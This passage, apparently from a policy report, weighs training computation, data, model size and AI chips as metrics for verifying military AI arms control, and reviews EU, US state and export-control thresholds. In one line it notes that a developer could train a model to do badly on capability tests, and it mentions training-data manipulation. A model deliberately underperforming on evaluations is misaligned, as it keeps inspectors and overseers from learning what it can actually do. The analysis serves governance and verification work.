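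Inference has also made it harder to define what counts as the model. Many models answer better when they compute for longer, so the same weights can perform at different levels. An agent is an AI system that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its owner can make it more capable by adding tools or running more copies, without changing the weights. An agent with access to a power company's controls could cause physical damage without a weapon. The counting rule would have to specify whether "the system" included the tools, and how much computation it could use.

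The largest training runs have become easier to measure because of the chips they need. Evaluators can also now give the same test to models from different developers, which would have made little sense when one developer had built a vehicle detector and another a translation program.

If a model continues to learn in use, an earlier test may no longer describe it. Reinhold and colleagues say that owners do not usually alter a deployed model, but that some retrain it on user feedback. They raise the possibility of prohibiting this in weapons that can identify and engage targets without further human input. In principle, an inspector could easily check for changes by comparing a digital fingerprint of the weights taken when the weapon was approved with one taken later. The inspector would still need proof that the weapon was running the fingerprinted file.

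### Choosing a property to limit

Heim and Koessler list six features that make training computation useful to regulators. It tracks risk, it is easy to measure, and it is difficult to circumvent. Regulators can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can verify it, and it rises with cost, which spares small companies. A treaty between rivals has less reason to spare small companies, but it has to protect military secrets and may need to remain in force for years. The criteria for arms control are therefore slightly different:

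- Link to the danger: a higher value should mean that the system can do more harm.
- Measurable before use: inspectors should be able to find a breach before anyone deploys the system.
- Checkable by an outsider: a rival's inspectors should reach the same number without relying on the owner's word.
- Low exposure of secrets: the check should reveal little else. Reinhold and Reuter warn that an attacker who knew a model's design and training data could rebuild it, predict its answers and design attacks that it would miss.
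- Hard to evade: a party should not be able to lower the value without also making the system less capable.
- Durable: the same value should mean much the same thing several years later.

The table applies these criteria to eight properties. The ratings are judgements, and all but the last row assume a large general-purpose model.

| Property | Link to danger | Measurable before use | Checkable by an outsider | Low exposure of secrets | Hard to evade | Durable |
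|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data volume | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Number of weights | Fair | Good | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Training computation | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| AI chips | Fair | Good | Good | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Power | Poor | Good | Good | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Network capacity | Poor | Good | Fair | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Test results | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair |
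| Weapon features | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good |

Chips and power rate well for verification because inspectors can measure them without reading code, but neither shows what a model can do. Test results indicate dangerous capabilities much more directly, but they rate only "fair" for measurement before use because evaluators need a trained model, and someone may have copied the weights by then. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests. Weapon features such as range stay meaningful for decades, but a software update can change how a weapon chooses its targets without any visible change.

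*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) identifies a similar trade-off. A model's capabilities are an imperfect guide to risk. The computation used to train it is a less direct guide, but is relatively easy to measure. The paper therefore opposes using computation thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Heim and Koessler recommend using them first to identify models that need closer testing.

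Arms control could use the same sequence, in which a measurement that reveals little determines when a more intrusive check is justified. Work on biological weapons offers a precedent. In the early 1990s, government experts examined 21 possible verification measures and, according to Persi Paoli and colleagues, acknowledged that some would work better in combination. States never adopted a verification system for those weapons, so the experts' conclusion remains untested there.

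### Data volume

Data volume is an obvious candidate because large models take so much data to train. For text, developers count tokens, which are words or parts of words. The count depends on the model's vocabulary, since one program may treat "disarmament" as a single token and another may split it into three, so a counting rule would need a standard vocabulary. It would also have to specify whether duplicates count, whether a second pass through the same text counts again, and how to combine text with photographs and sound. Counting bytes would avoid the vocabulary problem, but the count would then depend on compression, which can remove most of a video's bytes with little visible loss.

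Inspectors would also struggle to find the training data. Several large models of 2024 were trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes, which fits on two or three of the largest hard disks.

The amount of training data is a poor measure of how dangerous a system is. A few thousand labelled photographs may be enough to adapt an existing model to recognise one army's vehicles, while billions of product reviews would be of little military use. Developers can also produce data as they need it. AlphaZero, a program the company DeepMind presented in 2017, learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Language models trained with reinforcement learning likewise generate many of the attempts they learn from. A cap on collected data would not cover this generated data, and a cap that did would require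 inspectors to monitor training.

Armed forces would have good reasons to resist such inspections. Sonar recordings, for example, can reveal how well a navy's sensors work. Herpig also warns that attackers can compromise a model by manipulating its training data, so an army would be reluctant to give a rival's inspectors access to that data.

Controls on particular datasets are more promising than a general cap. Radar measurements of a military aircraft are scarce, have few civilian uses and are difficult for an outsider to recreate. Export officials could restrict trade in them, along the lines Reinhold and Reuter suggest, but the restrictions would depend on the kind of data and its buyers, and hardly at all on the number of bytes.

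### Model size

The size of a model is the number of its weights, also called parameters. Developers choose this number before training, and anyone with the model file can count the weights. An agreement would do better to count weights than to measure file size, because the file can shrink without losing any weights. A hundred billion weights stored at 16 bits each take up 200 gigabytes, but rounding each weight to 4 bits reduces the file to 50 gigabytes, often with only a modest loss of quality.

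Even the number of weights needs a counting rule, because some models use only part of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released by a Chinese company in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion per token. Without a rule, two inspectors could honestly report figures that differ by a factor of about 18.

Among models trained in similar ways, larger ones tend to be more capable, but a size limit gives developers a reason to train differently. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and learned from 300 billion tokens. In 2022 the company presented Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion weights but learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests, yet a ceiling of 100 billion weights would have prohibited only Gopher.

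Developers can also transfer some of a large model's abilities to a small one by training the small model on the large model's answers, a method called distillation. Size is still useful for judging where a model can run, since a model that needs a rack of servers will not fit inside a small drone. This constrains some weapons, but the constraint weakens as small models and portable chips improve.

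### Data and size together

A developer who had to keep a model small could compensate by training it on more data, and one with limited data could build a larger model, at least up to a point. Missile designers can similarly trade payload for range. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary export control group, accounts for this by using both measures. Its members restrict exports of missiles that can carry a 500-kilogram payload at least 300 kilometres, as Persi Paoli and colleagues explain.

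For AI models, multiplication combines the two properties. The computation needed to pretrain a typical language model is approximately:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of FLOP, *N* is the number of weights in use for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. The 6 is there because each weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the computer works out how to adjust the weights. By this formula, doubling either the weights or the tokens doubles the computation. Reinhold and colleagues instead describe the cost of training as rising exponentially with the size of the network or the complexity of the data.

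The formula gives about 5 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. DeepMind used almost the same amount of computation on each but divided it better between parameters and data for Chinchilla. A limit on computation would have treated the two models alike. It would not have measured what they could do, but it would have been less misleading than a limit that allowed only Chinchilla, the stronger model. Computation is also easier to verify than parameters or data. A developer can store extra data or weights on a few disks, but extra computation requires more chips or more time on them, and it uses electricity in either case. Inspectors can compare those physical quantities with what the developer has declared.

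## Limiting the computation used in training

Two separate calculations can show how much computation went into training a model, one based on the model and its training data and the other on the chips used to train it. If a developer's declaration is honest, the results should roughly agree. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which help companies apply the EU's AI Act, set out both methods.

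### Two ways to count

The calculation from the model uses the formula in the previous section, six operations for each weight and each token. A model with 400 billion weights that learns from 42 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁶ FLOP:

*C* ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4.2 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁶

The calculation from the chips multiplies four quantities:

*C* = chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

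Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second under ideal conditions, and utilisation is the share of that speed the chip actually achieves. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, or about 32,500 chips working for 90 days.

Both formulas contain a number that an outsider would struggle to check. One uses the token count, which comes from the developer's own records. The other uses utilisation, which depends on the software. Inspectors may be able to count chips and hours, but if they know only that utilisation is between 30 and 50 per cent, their highest estimate of the computation will be about 1.7 times their lowest.

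The European Commission accepts any estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. A company could therefore report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. This matters little if the only consequence of a mistake is a late notification. If a treaty banned runs above the threshold, its parties would have to agree in advance how to treat such a case, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear tests slightly above 150 kilotons.

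The two methods can also give different counts for an innocent reason. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. The Commission leaves these repeated calculations out of the count, but the chips still perform them, so an inspector working from the hardware would have to subtract them.

### What belongs in the count

Neither formula specifies which computation to count toward a model's total. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates attempts, which takes about two operations per weight for each token, and then learns from them, which takes about six. The count could include both steps or only the learning. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a developer who generates 100 samples of training data and keeps the best 10, and they count the computation used to generate all 100. At these rates, if the samples are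 equally long, generating them takes 200 units of computation and learning from the chosen 10 takes 60, so a rule that counted only the learning would miss more than three-quarters of the total.

The guidelines make an exception for generated data that anyone can obtain, because it may be indistinguishable from other public text. A developer could exploit this exception by publishing its generated data before training on it. The guidelines also exclude the computation used to train auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning.

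The Commission also excludes failed experiments. If a company discards the results, the computation does not count, even if its staff learned from them. This makes sense for a law about products, since the finished model contains none of that work. In a treaty, the exclusion would create a loophole, because a party caught with an undeclared training run could call it a failed experiment.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty with a stricter rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's weights, including large searches in which developers train many variants to find the best settings. However, the rule applies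 to one run at a time, and the draft has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, so a party could split a forbidden run into several permitted ones.

Rules differ most for developers who adapt somebody else's model. In the EU, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a company takes on the original provider's role if its modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the company cannot determine or estimate that figure, the threshold for models with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. California adds later fine-tuning to the original total, so, read literally, even a small adaptation of a model above the threshold produces another model above it. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 1047, a state bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fine-tuning has usually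 taken about 1 per cent of the pretraining computation, so the EU's allowance of a third is generous. An army could add 10²³ FLOP of military training to a 10²⁶ FLOP model and use only about a three-hundredth of that allowance.

The rule also needs to say how to count operations in different number formats. Chips work faster with shorter numbers, and an H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. If two 8-bit operations counted as one, developers could double their allowance by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit. The Commission counts every operation equally. Scher and colleagues use the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. California's law refers to "integer or floating-point operations", so developers can't avoid it by switching to whole numbers.

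*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the question of which computation should count for sparse models such as DeepSeek-V3, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on about 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the 37 billion parameters used for each token and 6 × 10²⁵ with all 671 billion. The lower figure is close to the number of operations the chips performed, but the Commission's guidelines define the formula in terms of total parameters. They offer it for "some dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, so a treaty would need to add a rule for sparse models.

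### Thresholds that bring duties

Current laws use training computation to decide which companies have extra obligations. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The model's provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The provider may contest the classification. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

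The Commission also uses a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, because developers typically use about that much to train a model with a billion weights. Exceeding this figure does not by itself make a model general-purpose. A chess program trained with 10²⁴ FLOP does not qualify, and by the same reasoning neither would a system that only recognises tanks. In any case, the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

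California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The law does not prohibit training larger models, but it imposes duties on their developers. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, these include publishing safety frameworks and transparency reports and reporting critical safety incidents.

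New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the governor signed in December 2025 combined thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators then adopted California's definition of covered models. They also changed the test for a "large frontier developer", which has additional duties, from computation to annual revenue above $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California uses the same revenue figure. A revenue test exempts small companies from the additional duties, but it would be useless in arms control because a military laboratory has no revenue.

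In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Thresholds that prohibit

The draft by Scher and colleagues is closer to traditional arms control because it would ban new training runs above its main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also ban post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, chiefly to prevent major changes to existing models. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them, so nobody could recall those models.

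A developer would need permission for a training run using between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but not for a smaller one. Before starting, it would have to submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the total computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the training site. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and would have to hand over copies of the model on request. An international technical body could stop the run if the model showed worrying abilities, and could make exceptions, for example for self-driving cars and medical technology.

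| Instrument | Threshold in operations | Status | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force | Published frameworks and reports, incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | From January 2027 | Duties similar to California's |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Revoked in 2025 | Reports to the government |
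| Draft agreement, monitoring | 10²² | Proposal | Prior approval and monitoring |
| Draft agreement, post-training | 10²³ | Proposal | Prohibition |
| Draft agreement, training | 10²⁴ | Proposal | Prohibition |

A threshold that only triggers paperwork can be crude. If it catches a harmless model, the company writes an unnecessary report, and if it misses a dangerous one, regulators may still find the model in another way. The AI Act, for example, lets the Commission designate models below the threshold. A threshold for a ban needs to be more accurate, because one set too low blocks useful research and one set too high permits the system that the treaty was meant to prevent. The draft agreement bases its ban on computation, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* advises against.

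Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they chose to limit training computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the ban slightly below the amount of computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, at a level where they did not expect models to be dangerous with the methods of 2025. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap ships, as a precedent for a ceiling below existing levels. But shipbuilders knew what a battleship of a given displacement could do, whereas Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that need further study.

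### How well computation tracks capability

The case for using computation is based on a pattern that OpenAI researchers described in 2020. As they trained language models with more computation, the models' errors in predicting text fell along a smooth curve. A tenfold increase in computation reduced the error measure by roughly a tenth. Models that predict text better usually perform better on other tasks too. Heim and Koessler relied on this link in 2024 when they recommended computation as a first filter.

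Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued against computation thresholds in the same year. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, summarises her argument that the link between computation and risk is neither stable nor monotonic, so a model trained with more computation is not always riskier. She also objected that thresholds ignore how people improve a model after training. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) similarly argued that smaller models trained on less data can set a new standard for what AI can do. It noted that most well-known commercial developers do not publish their FLOP figures, so much of the evidence on both sides consists of outside estimates.

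Later models have supported Hooker's objection to a fixed number. Scher and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. They describe both as near the frontier in 2025, yet both fell below the EU's threshold. They also found that more capable models still generally needed larger training runs. Computation can therefore help rank models built at about the same time with similar methods. It is much less useful for comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026, as a long-lived treaty would have to do.

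Legislators recognised part of this problem in *California SB 53* (2025), which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may require further legislation.

### How the number ages

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation developers need to reach a given level of performance. It improves when they find better model designs, training methods and data. If a level of performance takes *C*₀ FLOP today and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years it takes:

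*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*ᵗ

The table applies this formula to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column shows how long it would take before a run below the draft agreement's ban threshold could reach the same performance.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for the requirement to halve | FLOP needed after two years | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
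| 6 times | 4.6 months | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 3 months | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 2 months | 2.8 × 10²² | 1.1 years |

The threefold rate used by Scher and colleagues comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI and elsewhere. Ho's team compared language models from 2012 to 2023 on tests of text prediction. They estimated that the computation needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means that efficiency improved by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year. Even within this interval, the computation required after two years could be from 3.6 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

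The sixfold rate lies just above the interval. The 16- and 60-fold rates are assumptions for testing how a limit would hold up and have no comparable error range. They are worth testing because Ho's team measured text prediction, which misses much of what reinforcement learning and distillation have since added. But these rates may not last. A 60-fold annual gain would reduce the computation required 3,600-fold in two years. A small model that matches a large one on popular tests may still know less or fail more often on unfamiliar tasks.

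Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite Ho's estimate that the transformer, the model design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own, which equals nearly two years of average progress. If progress were steady, inspectors would have some warning that a limit was becoming too loose, but a jump of this kind could make it too loose before the parties met to discuss it.

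Increased spending on training also changes the effect of a threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 would exceed 10²⁶, with more models added each year than the year before. It warned that regulators might be unable to keep up, and that the rules could burden developers whose models posed less risk. This is a reason to raise a reporting threshold, whereas improved efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold for a prohibition, since dangerous abilities become available with less computation. A treaty that used one number for both purposes would face pressure both to raise and to lower it.

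### Computation after training

A limit on training does not cover inference, where developers can let a model reason for longer or have it make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

This holds only if the attempts are independent and somebody can recognise a success. Software that breaks into a computer meets the second condition well, because the attacker can see whether it worked.

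None of the laws described above imposes a duty based on this later computation. In a hypothetical example from Ansari, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers once might take only 10²⁴ if the model could make many attempts or reason at length. He also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways around a training threshold: using inference heavily, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a trained model. A counting rule can deal with the last three by including the computation behind the reused weights, as the Commission's guidelines do for combined weights.

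Adding inference to the training total would not solve the problem. If the 400-billion-weight model from the earlier example writes 10,000 tokens in each of 50 attempts at a task, it uses about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Inference would equal the training computation only after 250 million such tasks, and the total would then mainly reflect how many customers the model had. A useful limit would have to apply to the computation spent on one task, and inspectors would need to know where one task ended and the next began.

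Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Fifteen already had some technical basis in commercial products, but he judged none of them adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself, which is the adversary an arms control agreement has to assume. He rated technical readiness himself, and a second rater checked seven of the ratings and agreed with five. One reason Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous models from being trained is that controls on inference would have to be more intrusive. Scher and Thiergart (2024) had already accepted in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that agreements might later need to cover inference or post-training.

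### Learning from a larger model

Distillation creates a different gap. Suppose the 400-billion-weight model generates two trillion tokens of training text for a 20-billion-weight model. Generating the text takes 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training the small model on it takes 2.4 × 10²³. The Commission would count both if the text was private, but it excludes the 10²⁶ FLOP used to train the large model. The small model's counted total is therefore 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a fifth of the EU threshold.

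The draft agreement would count even less computation, because it defines a training run to include only the computation that optimises weights. At 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, the small model would not be banned but would still need approval, which inspectors could refuse if distillation was not on the list of permitted techniques.

New York tried to close this gap with the RAISE Act, which as first signed also covered models that developers made by distilling a frontier model, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Such a rule works when a company distils its own model and keeps records. It is harder to apply when a developer trains on text from the internet, which contains large amounts of AI-generated writing. The developer may not know which model produced that writing, and an inspector would have trouble proving that the developer knew.

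### Keeping a limit useful

Better methods make a limit on computation less effective, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. Their draft bans work that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, but allows for narrow applications. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned work, and would rely on intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers to find violations.

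The argument for also banning research is hard to avoid if the aim is a long-lasting ban. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the chip clusters that inspectors need to watch become three times smaller each year, until ordinary consumer computers are a concern. But a ban on research has no unit or threshold, and testing a promising idea may take only a small experiment. The parties would have to judge the purpose of scientific work, the same difficulty that defeated limits on cyber tools. Watching a few thousand researchers would also achieve less if AI systems did much of the research.

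Another remedy is to combine computation with other criteria. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* shows that the Commission also considers the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data when it decides whether to designate a model individually. Such a list helps a regulator who can make the final decision, but rival governments could weigh the same criteria differently and reach opposite conclusions.

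Requiring a second criterion can also weaken a limit. The original RAISE Act required both 10²⁶ operations and a cost of more than $100 million. A run of that size takes 70 million chip-hours, so it reaches $100 million only if an hour on an H100 costs at least about $1.40. If the price fell to a dollar, the law would no longer cover the same run, although the model would be just as capable. By contrast, an alternative threshold, such as the revoked US order's lower figure for biological data, can only add models to the group that regulators examine.

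Negotiators could instead limit "effective compute", a measure described in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that adjusts the count for efficiency. If a developer's methods are nine times as efficient as those of an agreed base year, 10²⁴ FLOP would count as 9 × 10²⁴. This would keep the threshold closer to a constant level of performance. However, an inspector would need to know the developer's methods, which are among its most valuable secrets, to calculate the multiplier. The parties would also need to agree on which tests to use to measure efficiency, since a new method may help more with mathematics than with writing.

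A simpler precaution is to set the limit well below the level that causes concern. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* describes a threshold below the frontier as the most cautious choice but warns that it could impose unnecessary burdens. Each tenfold reduction in the limit adds about two years of margin if training efficiency triples every year, but less than seven months if it grows 60-fold. A lower limit therefore also needs a procedure for revising it.

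*Article 51* of the AI Act already requires the European Commission to amend the Act's training-compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. It sets no fixed timetable, and the threshold was still 10²⁵ floating-point operations in July 2026. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the limits.

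Under the draft agreement, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. Either country could therefore block a permanent reduction. While they disagreed, the old threshold would remain in force and become steadily more permissive.

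Negotiators could reverse that default by writing a schedule into the treaty. The limit might fall threefold each year unless both countries agreed to leave it unchanged. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then fall to 1.1 × 10²³ after two years and to 10²² after a little more than four. The schedule could still be too slow or too fast, but a deadlock would no longer loosen the treaty. Each reduction would bring smaller groups of chips within the treaty's scope, so inspectors would have more groups to find.

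## Counting and tracking AI chips

Inspectors can work out how many chips someone would need to exceed a limit on training computation. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP that lasts 100 days takes about 29,000 Nvidia H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, according to the chip formula in the previous section. Scher and colleagues report that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 29,000 would cost roughly $900 million.

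Chips are the easiest part of AI development to count. They are physical objects with serial numbers, their makers publish their speed, and few companies can produce them. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. An inspector can tell an AI chip from a phone processor by its large amount of fast memory and its circuits for multiplying matrices. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips through this narrow supply chain to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

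A simple count of chips would still be misleading because a new chip can do many times the work of an old one, so the parties need a common unit of computing power.

### Scoring a chip

Export officials have long needed such a unit for computers. Since 2006 the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list has used "adjusted peak performance", which counts trillions of operations per second on numbers at least 64 bits long. Officials multiply the count by 0.9 for processors that handle many numbers at once and by 0.3 for others. The limit started at 0.75, and members had raised it to 70 by the early 2020s because ordinary computers kept exceeding it.

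64-bit precision matters for forecasting the weather or simulating a nuclear explosion, but AI training usually uses 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia's H100 performs about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second. The newer B300 is more than twice as fast at 16-bit work but performs only about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations a second. Wassenaar's measure would therefore rate the B300 about fifty times lower than the H100, even though it is the better AI chip.

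In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, introduced a measure better suited to AI. Total processing performance, or TPP, multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the 2022 limit of 4,800. The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is half as long, so the score stays the same. When number formats give different scores, the highest score counts.

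### How Nvidia redesigned its chips

The 2022 rule required a licence only if a chip reached a TPP of 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Large training runs need fast links because thousands of chips must keep sharing results. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second. It later made the same change to the H100 and called the result the H800.

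The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months. The H800's slower links between chips did not prevent it from training a model close to the frontier.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition. A chip now needed a licence if it had a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres. The density threshold stops buyers from getting around the TPP limit with large numbers of small, efficient chips. BIS also placed lighter controls on chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

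| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed, gigabytes per second | Caught in 2022 | Caught in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia responded with the H20, which stayed just below the limits set by the lighter controls. It has 15 per cent of the H100's processing power but reads its memory about a fifth faster. Memory speed often determines how quickly a model can write text, because the chip has to read the model's weights again for each token. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for inference. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China.

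The same would happen under a treaty. Once a score determines which chips a country may have, designers will look for performance that the score doesn't measure. The agreement would need several metrics, with a limit on each, and a quick way to add new metrics.

### Where the export limits stood in late 2026

Exporters still need a licence to send chips above the 2023 limits to China, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has become more willing to grant one. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a technology vendor's blog post, calculates a TPP of 15,832 for the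 H200 and 20,800 for the MI325X. The ceiling is therefore just above the MI325X and well below Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, whose B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. The rule does not include a calculation linking the 21,000 figure to a level of danger.

The January rule also limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the number shipped to customers in the United States. If American customers had bought a million H200s, Chinese customers could receive 500,000, enough for 17 simultaneous runs of the size described above. Before export, an independent American laboratory has to confirm the chips' performance, which it can do by testing a sample it chooses from each batch. Treaty inspectors could use the same method, although each side would want a laboratory it trusted.

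None of this covered Chinese companies that rented chips abroad. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid existing restrictions. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know a data centre will give a company from China, or another country on a restricted list, access to more than 12 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, they could perform 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, slightly less than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They could match DeepSeek-V3's training run in a little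 over four months, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years.

A company could try to stay under the limit by renting 700 chips from each of several data centres, so the rule adds up the capacity of linked sites. These include sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also applies when somebody else uses the chips to train a model for a restricted company. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. Officials enforcing the limit will therefore have to find out what the chips are used for as well as how many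 there are.

Congress may tighten the rules again. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip bills in the annual defence package, which had not yet passed. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, is intended to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the Match Act would require American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia said it had stopped selling H200s under licence in China.

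Export controls have tested the units that a treaty could use. They also show how much a threshold can depend on policy, because BIS will now consider licences for chips with more than four times the TPP at which control begins. But they are not arms control between the United States and China, since Washington sets the limits alone and does not count its own chips.

### Building an international register

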